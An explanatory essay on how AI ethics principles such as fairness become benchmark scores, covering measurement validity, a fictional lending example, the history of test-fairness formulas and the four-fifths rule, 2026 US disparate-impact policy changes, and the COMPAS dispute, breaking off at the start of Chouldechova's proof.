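# What gets lost when ethical principles are converted into benchmark metrics

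## How an ethical principle becomes a test score

AI ethics principles are general commitments, such as "AI systems should be fair", that companies, governments and other bodies publish to guide how people build and use AI. A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, consisting of a set of questions or cases and a rule that turns a system's answers into a number. Developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe or unbiased. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that such scores turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of "safety".

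Turning an ethical principle into a test score takes a series of choices. Each one settles a question the principle left open and drops part of what people meant by it.

### The published principles

Most of the principles date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, charities and professional societies, with one from a federation of unions and one from a political party. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents. None came from an individual African or South American country.

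The three researchers sorted the contents under eleven headings:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
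| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, though the first five each appeared in more than half. Some of this agreement was only in wording. Under "fairness", some documents asked developers to remove bias from their data, while others called for respect for diversity, a right to appeal against decisions, compensation for people harmed by a system, or a fair share of AI's benefits. The transparency documents disagreed about what developers should disclose: source code, uses of data, known limitations, or investments. Almost none of the documents defined dignity, beyond one remark that humans have it and robots don't. *From What to How*, a 2019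 review of ethics tools, compared five of the better-known frameworks and described the consensus among them as fragile because they used different terms and had different gaps.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the best-known objection. The lists look a lot like the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt thinks medical ethics works tolerably well because of conditions that AI development mostly lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a formal duty. They have centuries of professional norms, ethics committees, precedents and licensing boards that turn broad commitments into daily rules, and courts that punish negligence. AI developers have little of this. They answer mainly to employers and shareholders, and they don't need a licence to work.

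That leaves only the wording to guide developers, and in Mittelstadt's view words like "fair" and "dignity" are "not specific enough to be action-guiding". Reasonable people interpret them in conflicting ways, but the conflict stays hidden until somebody has to build something. Agreeing on a principle also doesn't settle what it requires in practice, because each step from the principle to a concrete requirement needs its own justification. A hundred firms can sign a statement that AI should be fair without any of them agreeing that a lending model should approve men and women at equal rates.

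Mittelstadt warned against simplifying ethical debates until the concepts become computable and shallow. But he also wrote that principles "remain vacuous until tested", by which he meant tried out in practice. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes audits inside companies, accepts that lists of principles are vague but argues that once a company has declared its principles, its auditors can check a system against them before release.

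### Four levels between the word and the number

Fairness and safety are constructs, qualities that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this vocabulary from the social sciences into the debate on AI fairness. One of its examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher might reasonably use income to measure it, but income would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Operationalization is the choice of observable quantities and rules to represent a construct. Even measuring height requires some of these choices, such as whether to count shoes and how to measure a person in a wheelchair.

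In AI research, the result is usually a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods, and many later papers cite this definition. The metric is the rule that turns observations into a number, and each question or prompt in the dataset is an item. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the correct one.

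Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the process of turning a construct into a number into four levels. They adapted the scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who worried in 2001 that others in their field were publishing measurements without asking whether they reflected the intended concepts.

1. The background concept: everything that people mean by the word.
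2. The systematized concept: one explicit definition, with an account of which observable things reveal it.
3. The measurement instruments: labelling guidelines, software classifiers, scoring rules and so on.
4. The measurements: the numbers that come out.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The first level covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. At the second, the researchers pick some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities), adopt a definition, and list patterns of language that fit it, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They define the extent of demeaning text in an answer as the number of times these patterns occur. The third level involves practical decisions, such as who counts the patterns. Sociolinguists, members of the groups and online pieceworkers may well count differently. Running the procedure on a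 model's answers then produces a figure.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), which uses the same scheme, treats validity problems as slippage between the levels. Wallach and her co-authors say the most common slip is to jump from the first level to the third. Nobody then writes down the definition, and the people who write the code or label the data settle it as they go. For example, a privacy benchmark might test whether a model repeats pieces of its training data. Before it can produce a score, someone must decide whether a repeated passage counts at thirty tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or fifty, and whether a translation counts. These decisions change what the score means.

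*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives some idea of how common the problem is. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested. They singled out benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), with "harmlessness" as the example.

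### Fair lending as a worked example

One example is the principle "lending should be fair," applied to a bank that uses a model to decide on loan applications. The bank's figures are fictional.

People mean many things by fair lending. A bank should not refuse someone because of race or sex. Two people with the same finances should get the same answer. Different groups should be approved for loans at similar rates. The interest should not be ruinous, a person who is refused should learn why and be able to appeal, and perhaps a neighbourhood that banks shunned for decades deserves extra effort. A bank could easily meet half of these standards and fail the rest.

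The bank's auditors choose to treat the model as fair if it approves the same share of applicants from group A as from group B. This choice is defensible because it requires no guesses about anyone's motives and detects disadvantage that nobody intended. But it leaves out price, explanation and appeal. It also leaves out how individual applicants are treated, since a model can match the approval rates of two groups while deciding arbitrarily within both. Jacobs and Wallach add that such measures cover only the system itself, so they omit the society around it and any idea of correcting past injustice.

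Next, the auditors take last year's completed applications, group the applicants by the box they ticked on the form, and subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. This measurement excludes people who left the box blank, people who gave up halfway through the application, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

The model approved 840 of Group A's 1,200 completed applications (70%) and 440 of Group B's 800 (55%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

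How much of that figure comes from the bank, and how much from the auditors' choices? Suppose another 50 people from group A and 200 from group B had started an application and withdrawn it. If the auditors count those people as not approved, the rates become 840 out of 1,250 (67.2%) and 440 out of 1,000 (44%), and the gap grows to 23.2 points. The bank has done nothing different. The definition matters even more. Here are the original 2,000 applications again, split by income:

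| | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 720 / 900 (80%) | 240 / 300 (80%) | 0 |
| Lower income | 120 / 300 (40%) | 200 / 500 (40%) | 0 |
| All applicants | 840 / 1,200 (70%) | 440 / 800 (55%) | 15 points |

Within each income band, the model approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap arises because three quarters of group A's applicants fall in the higher band, compared with three eighths of group B's. If the auditors had defined fairness as equal treatment of people with similar incomes, they would have reported a gap of zero from the same files.

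Neither figure is a mistake. Whether a bank should answer for a difference in incomes that it did not create is a moral and political question, and more arithmetic won't help with it. Jacobs and Wallach think that most disputes over fairness metrics are like this. They look technical and are really about values, and the mathematics keeps out the people whom the system affects most. (Nor can the auditors simply adopt every definition, since researchers have proved that some popular ones cannot all hold at once outside special cases.)

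American regulators disagree about this choice. In law, a practice has a disparate impact when it falls harder on one group, whatever the lender intended. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The agency also said that the Fair Housing Act does permit such tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. In October two civil-society groups sued over the federal change,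 as Rouzer (2026) announced for one of the organizations representing them in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The fictional bank's gap is 15 points under all of these regimes, but whether it could support a claim of discrimination depends on the definition in force.

The final figure also leaves out uncertainty. If these applicants are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 points. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The figure also counts a refused mortgage the same as a refused store card. And the bank could bring the gap to zero by approving 120 more people from group B or by refusing 180 more from group A. Both options would get the same perfect score, though hardly anyone would call them equally fair.

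To turn this into a benchmark, a researcher would give the same 2,000 files to several lending models and rank the models by the size of the gap.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The bank's 15 points are a good measure of the difference in approval rates, but interpreting them as a measure of fairness requires an argument.

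Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or it can measure something outside the construct, as when a difficult text in a history exam lowers the scores of students who know the history but read slowly. Most tests do some of both. Researchers therefore look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that the answer is always a matter of degree.

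Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the full scope of a construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, contrasts that full scope with "only an easily measurable subset" of it. For example, measuring fairness in lending only by the gap in approval rates has low content validity because it leaves out interest rates.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree. Suppose investigators sent pairs of applicants with identical finances, one from each group, to twenty banks. If the approval gap measures unfair treatment, the banks with the widest gaps should also treat the pairs most unequally. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs can be told apart. If the approval gap at those banks rose and fell with the income difference between the two groups' applicants, it would mostly measure income,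 even though it was meant to measure fairness.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test that should be related to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from Obermeyer and colleagues' work on American health care, where risk models used patients' future costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health, because people with less access to care have lower costs for the same illness. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black.

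The last kind of validity concerns a measure's consequences, and the authorities disagree about how to treat it. Jacobs and Wallach list consequential validity as a separate aspect, and hold that people should not use a measurement where its effects would compromise values they want to uphold. Messick also included consequences in validity, but refused to make them a separate type. He held that a bad consequence makes the use of a test invalid only if it comes from a flaw in the test, such as a missing part of the construct. Otherwise the test has measured something real but unwelcome, and the remedy is a matter for policy. This distinction helps people decide whether to fix the test or the conditions it measures, but it is harder to apply when the construct is itself ethical. If the bank closes its gap by refusing more of group A, that could be a bad policy response to a sound measure, or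 proof that the measure left out something essential to fairness. The second reading seems more natural, but it presupposes a view about what fairness is.

Of the 445 benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 53% came with some evidence of construct validity. A benchmark that nobody has validated may still be decent, but a reader of the score has no way to know. Branford and Kraft go too far when they infer from this sort of gap in the evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless.

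### What a score adds

Scores repair some defects of principles, and benchmarks developed largely because people noticed this. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and DARPA, the American defence research agency, developed the Common Task Framework for speech recognition and machine translation. Raji and colleagues describe it as a response to the complaint that glamorous theories were misleading the field about actual performance. Everyone competed on the same task with the same public training data, and a referee scored the entries. Researchers who used to get results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Face recognition went through a similar change in the 1990s. The American government's standards institute reported that before the government built a shared database of faces, there was "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

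Two banks may both declare a commitment to fairness, and no one can say which declaration is worth more. If a fairness metric shows a gap of 15 points at one bank and 6 at the other, people at least have a difference to discuss. Such scores are harder to verify than scores in speech recognition, where a transcript is right or wrong and anyone can check it against the recording. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no agreed answers to check a score against, which is why they want so much evidence of other kinds.

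A score also lets outsiders check the work. Anyone who has the files and the rule can redo the calculation or object to the rule. The argument over withdrawn applications, which moved the gap from 15 points to 23, was possible only because the auditors had written down whom they counted. Published definitions are open to the same scrutiny. In the demeaning-text example, Wallach and colleagues imagine people with disabilities reading the list of patterns and pointing out that it omits a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational". Readers couldn't make that correction to the sentence "AI should respect human dignity", because it doesn't list any patterns.

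A score can also show that an organization has broken a promise. Mittelstadt observed that a developer loses nothing by signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations, and may improve its reputation. A bank that promises only to be fair can keep repeating the promise whatever is in its records, but if it promises to keep a gap below five points, a gap of 15 breaks that promise.

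## The historical record: fairness in school and employment tests since the 1960s

The fictional bank's auditors had to choose a definition of fairness before they could calculate anything. Psychologists working on school and employment tests faced the same choice in the 1960s and 1970s, and they wrote down many of the formulas that AI researchers use today. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces that debate and matches its formulas to the modern ones.

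### Civil rights law and test bias

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by employers, and Title VI prohibited it by universities and other bodies that receive federal money. Many of these employers and universities selected people with standardized tests, and critics asked whether the tests discriminated. In Illinois, a state examiner found in 1964 that Motorola had discriminated against a black applicant, Leon Myart, by using a five-minute screening test that did not account for deprived backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it never ruled on whether the test was fair.

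The US Supreme Court gave a clearer answer in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, recounts the case. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the lack of intent was no defence, because the requirements disqualified black applicants at a higher rate and were not significantly related to job performance.

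After that, the legality of a test could depend on how well its scores predicted performance, which was a question for psychologists. One of them, Robert Guion, had already written in 1966 that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence".

Others wanted the tests stopped, including the Association of Black Psychologists, which called for a moratorium on standardized testing in 1969. In 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, demanded a moratorium on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that interviews and other alternatives would allow more subjective bias. The formulas were of little use in this dispute because they compared ways of designing or using a test and assumed there would be one.

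### Four definitions and a comparison

In the formulas below, R is a person's test score, Y is the later result the test should predict (such as college grades or job performance), and G is the person's group. The admission cutoff is r\*, which may differ between groups, and y\* is the level of Y that counts as success.

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition fits a single line to everyone's test scores (R) and grades (Y), so that the predicted grade is α + βR. The test is biased for a group if the line's predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. A test is therefore fair only if the average error, Y − (α + βR), is zero for every group at every score.

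Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence that the test was biased. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to get. This suggests bias in their favour only if the grades are fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT could be biased against black students and the grades even more so.

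Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's approach treated Y as a perfect measure. Thorndike also thought that fairness belonged to the use of a test, much as Messick later said of validity. On this definition, each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who could succeed:

P(R ≥ r\* given G) ÷ P(Y ≥ y\* given G) is the same for every group.

Nancy Cole's definition of 1973 considers only the people who could succeed, and requires that they have the same chance of admission whatever their group:

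P(R ≥ r\* given Y ≥ y\* and G) is the same for every group.

In the same year, Robert Linn described but did not recommend the reverse condition, which requires the same share of those admitted from each group to succeed.

These can sound like different wordings of one idea. Suppose a college has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and that 60 of the first and 40 of the second would graduate if admitted. It admits 60 people from group A, of whom 48 graduate. How many should it admit from group B? (The numbers are invented.)

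| Admitted | Of these, graduate | Thorndike: admitted ÷ able to graduate | Cole: share of able applicants admitted | Linn: share of admitted who graduate | Share of all applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 60 | 48 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Group B: 30 | 24 | 0.75 | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Group B: 40 | 28 | 1.00 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Group B: 50 | 32 | 1.25 | 80% | 64% | 50% |
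| Group B: 60 | 34 | 1.50 | 85% | 57% | 60% |

Each of the four options for group B matches group A in exactly one of the last four columns. Group B gets 30 places under Linn's condition, 40 under Thorndike's, 50 under Cole's, and 60 under the bank auditors' definition, which is equal selection rates.

In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed the competing definitions of fairness in terms of correlations. Here ρ(G,R) is the correlation between group and score, ρ(G,Y) is the correlation between group and result, and ρ(R,Y) is the correlation between score and result. Each definition sets a value for ρ(G,R). The last column gives that value when ρ(G,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(R,Y) is 0.5.

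| Darlington's definition | Permitted ρ(G,R) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary's | ρ(G,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| 2. Thorndike's | ρ(G,Y) | 0.2 |
| 3. Group has no link to score once the result is known | ρ(G,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| 4. Group has no link to score at all | 0 | 0 |

The first and third definitions pull in opposite directions as a test gets worse. If ρ(R,Y) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, Cleary's definition lets the correlation between group and score rise to 0.8, while the third cuts the limit to 0.05. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the result is unrelated to group. Thorndike's lies between the first and third, but Darlington did not expect that to settle anything, since psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise". (The translation into correlations is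 exact only under assumptions about how the variables are distributed, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note.)

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick's lead article compared the existing definitions and added two stricter ones. The first, an extension of Cole's, requires that people who would succeed have equal chances of admission across groups, and that people who would fail have equal chances of rejection. Machine learning researchers now call this equalized odds. The second extends Linn's definition to cover the people turned away as well as those admitted.

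Petersen and Novick recommended neither because both needed unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a mistake in this reasoning, since equal chances of correct admission and correct rejection do not require both groups to have the same share of people who would succeed. Petersen and Novick's main objection, which did not depend on this point, was that rules for group parity could end up authorizing the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible result, counting reduced disadvantage as a benefit, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

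### Why the search stalled

Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after that issue. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because the field had no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair, and the profession's idea of fairness often differed from the public's.

Hutchinson and Mitchell infer the reasons from what the researchers wrote at the time. Several had concluded that the definitions encoded different values and that there were no statistical grounds for choosing between them. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to rival ethical theories, such as individualism and proportional representation. Darlington proposed putting the value judgement into the formula. An institution would pick the test that best predicted Y − kG, where k is the weight it places on group membership. This is honest because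 somebody has to announce a value for k, but few institutions would want to. Neither Congress nor the courts said clearly how to weigh social justice against the claims of individuals.

Testing specialists turned from asking whether a whole test was fair to checking individual questions for bias, a method called differential item functioning. Under Janice Scheuneman's 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Suppose 70% of one group and 45% of another get a question right, even though all of these students have a total score of 50. Ideally, reviewers then look for the cause and perhaps remove the question.

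This method was practical, and test designers still use it. It works by treating the total score as the measure of ability, so it can't detect a disadvantage that is equal across all questions. Such a disadvantage lowers the group's total scores too, and no single question stands out.

Employment offices adopted one of the disputed definitions without public debate. From 1981 the United States Employment Service ranked each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. This gave every group the same spread of ranks, which satisfies Darlington's fourth definition. The practice became a national controversy, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

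### The four-fifths rule

Enforcement agencies needed a quick way to choose which employers to investigate, even though psychologists still disagreed. In 1972 California's fair employment commission adopted one, the four-fifths rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) found no official reason for the figure. By one account, some drafters wanted a threshold of 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. The drafters would have preferred a test of statistical significance, but the staff enforcing the guidelines couldn't run one.

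Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. To apply it, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. Suppose an employer tests 200 men and 200 women and hires 120 of the men (60%) and 90 of the women (45%). The ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, so the employer fails the screen.

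Under the Guidelines, if the ratio was too low, the employer had to justify the test with evidence of its validity. This could be evidence that scores correlated with performance at work, that the test's content represented the job, or that the test measured a characteristic important to the job. The agencies' explanatory notes called the ratio a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition". The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was then facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to put the serious ones first.

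The rule was crude, so the Guidelines also let the agencies depart from it. If the same employer had tested only 20 men and 20 women and hired 12 of the men and 9 of the women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.83. On a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in three, compared with about three times in a thousand for the larger groups. The agencies could therefore disregard a low ratio from a small sample, or act on a ratio above four-fifths if the difference was statistically and practically significant. They could also consider whether an employer had discouraged some people from applying or had made a special effort to recruit them.

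A ratio test can also fail an employer with a small gap in hiring rates and pass one with a much larger gap. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81, although its gap of 17 percentage points affects far more people.

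Courts never adopted the four-fifths rule as their test for discrimination. A disparate-impact case has three stages. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a group. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business as well, though few plaintiffs do. The four-fifths ratio bears only on the first stage, where judges usually prefer significance tests.

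### From rule of thumb to software

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues published a definition of disparate impact for datasets. It compares the chance of a favourable decision in two groups:

P(yes given minority) ÷ P(yes given majority) ≤ 0.8.

Watkins and Chen traced how the wording changed between the Guidelines and this formula. The Guidelines described what "will generally be regarded as evidence of" disparate impact, while the formula "defines" it. The formula also replaces hiring with any decision that has a good and a bad outcome, and reduces the racial and ethnic categories to two groups. It compares the minority's rate with the majority's, whereas the Guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group's. If a firm hires 45% of its majority applicants and 60% of its minority applicants, the ratio is 0.75 under the Guidelines and 1.33, a passing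 value, under the formula.

When Watkins and Chen surveyed seven free and commercial programs for checking models for fairness in February 2022, six suggested some version of this 80% threshold. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applied that range to other measures too, such as false positive rates (the share of people without the predicted outcome whom a model wrongly flags). Fairplay's mortgage monitor used the threshold although the federal fair-lending rules don't mention it. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and at least one data scientist using it took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

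Much of the legal process was lost in the conversion. A program that reports the ratio does not check whether the practice caused the gap, whether the employer had a good reason for using it, or whether another practice would have served the same purpose with less harm. Lawyers can argue for years over the choice of comparison group, but the program uses whatever group is in the dataset.

Watkins and Chen worry that people will mistake a passing ratio for legal compliance and optimize for it. They invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once it becomes a target. They concede that Feldman and colleagues said they used the 0.8 figure for "notational convenience only", and that it is hard to prove that their paper caused the toolkits to adopt it. Watkins and Chen also had no data on how the toolkits affected anyone. The toolkits had more than 600,000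 downloads in total, but a download doesn't show that somebody relied on the threshold.

Raghavan and Kim think the change in timing matters most. A court applies the ratio to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants, while a developer uses it beforehand to find the most accurate model whose ratio stays above 0.8. Some developers do this by hand, removing data that contribute to the gap and rebuilding the model until it passes. They may never learn why the gap was there. A developer can also make a model pass by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, which changes nothing for the people who later apply. And since the ratio doesn't measure who would have done well in the job, a model that picks people at random passes easily.

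If the model passes, a rejected applicant may be unable to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, in which case the court never considers business necessity or alternatives. This account of the incentives is plausible, and Raghavan and Kim cite earlier studies of hiring software as evidence of how developers work. But it does not show how often a passing model hides discrimination.

### The case for a crude screen

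Raghavan and Kim still want to keep tests that compare selection rates. The definitions of Cleary, Thorndike and Cole all need the outcome Y, and an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Where Y exists, it may be biased. If a firm has given women unfairly poor performance reviews, a model that reproduces the reviews will look accurate, and a fairness test based on them will find nothing wrong. Comparing selection rates doesn't rely on the reviews, so it will still show the gap between men and women.

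Raghavan and Kim also argue that developers can often build several models with about the same accuracy but very different gaps between groups, and that pressure from a simple test gives them a reason to look for those with smaller gaps. They would add checks of accuracy for each group and of whether the same score means the same thing in each, and they would not give firms legal immunity for passing. It seems right to use a poor result as a reason to investigate without letting a good result rule out an investigation.

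The chance to search among models is also a reason not to treat the 1970s as a forecast for AI. Thorndike, Linn and Cole mostly took the test as given and argued about how to use it, whereas a developer can change the model itself and has data on outcomes while building it. Still, the two periods closely resemble each other. Cole's definition reappeared in 2016 as "equality of opportunity", and researchers again found that their definitions conflicted, this time with more general proofs. In both periods, people turned a dispute about values into formulas without resolving it. This suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to one profession, but two episodes are not enough to show that AI research must stall as the earlier work did.

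### The rule's standing in late 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement in employment as well as in lending. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In the office's view, disparate impact should be used only to expose likely intentional discrimination, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests should be presumed job-related. The office also objected to the burden of proving validity, counting 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the kind of evidence.

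The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion argues in part that employers who fear a bad ratio will treat the ratio as a target and make decisions by race to meet it. It cites the New Haven fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. Raghavan and Kim, whose politics on this are very different, also expect organizations to aim for an acceptable number. They would respond by considering more kinds of evidence, while the Office of Legal Counsel would make liability much harder to prove.

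Former agency leaders dispute the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They say that Supreme Court precedent allows Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination and its disparate-impact provision to operate without conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The Uniform Guidelines are close to rescission. The government's personnel office deleted references to them from federal hiring rules, effective July 31 (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The proposal went to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). That month the commission also voted to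 rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). No report of a final rule on the Guidelines had appeared by early December.

If the EEOC rescinded the Guidelines, its decision would not bind the other agencies that adopted them or repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Civil rights groups and private plaintiffs, who brought most of the cases that shaped this area of law, could still sue under the statute.

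## Mathematical proofs: definitions of fairness that cannot all be met

In 2016, a dispute over a risk score used in American courts revived a conflict between definitions of fairness that psychologists had left unresolved in the 1970s. The two sides studied the same tool in the same county, applied different criteria and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers soon proved that no tool can satisfy both criteria except in special cases.

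### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire covers prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. Judges in many parts of the United States see the scores when they decide whom to release before trial, and some see them at sentencing or parole.

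In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counted scores above 4 as high risk and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Among those who were not rearrested, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high risk, according to Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021). The opposite mistake, a low-risk label for someone who was later rearrested, was nearly twice as common for white defendants.

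Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Other critics of the report checked the scores themselves and reached much the same conclusion. For example, *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

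Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that the labels were about equally reliable across races, but the error rates differed widely. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and proposed 7, but the error rates differed widely at that cutoff too.

Jacobs and Wallach point out that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the number of "reoffenders" in the data partly reflects policing. This affects everyone in the argument, because all the error rates and reliability figures come from those data.

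### The criteria in words and symbols

Let Y be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. S is the person's risk score and G is their group. A score is "High" if it is above the chosen cutoff and "Low" otherwise.

| Criterion | Requirement | Must be the same for every group |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | People with the same score reoffend equally often | P(Y = 1 given S = s and G), at every score s |
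| Predictive parity | People with a high-risk label reoffend equally often | P(Y = 1 given High and G) |
| Error-rate balance | People who do not reoffend are equally likely to get a high-risk label, and people who do are equally likely to get a low-risk one | P(High given Y = 0 and G) and P(Low given Y = 1 and G) |
| Statistical parity | High-risk labels are equally common | P(High given G) |

The probability in predictive parity is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and the two in error-rate balance are called the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Most of this would have been familiar in 1973, when Linn described predictive parity and Cole in effect proposed equal false negative rates. The fictional bank's auditors chose statistical parity, which Chouldechova set aside because it is hard to justify when the task is to predict crime.

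A tool can be calibrated at every score and still fail predictive parity, because the high-risk label covers several scores. If the high-risk members of one group mostly score 10 and those of another mostly score 5, the label will be correct more often for the first group.

A judge who sees the label needs the PPV, which is the probability that a person with that label will reoffend. A defendant who stayed out of trouble wants to know the FPR, which is the probability that someone who does not reoffend gets the label anyway.

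### Chouldechova's identity

The short proof for high-risk and low-risk labels starts with one group of N people, divided into four cells: true positives (TP), who are labeled high-risk and reoffend; false positives (FP), who are labeled high-risk and do not reoffend; false negatives (FN), who are labeled low-risk and reoffend; and true negatives (TN), who are labeled low-risk and do not reoffend. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.

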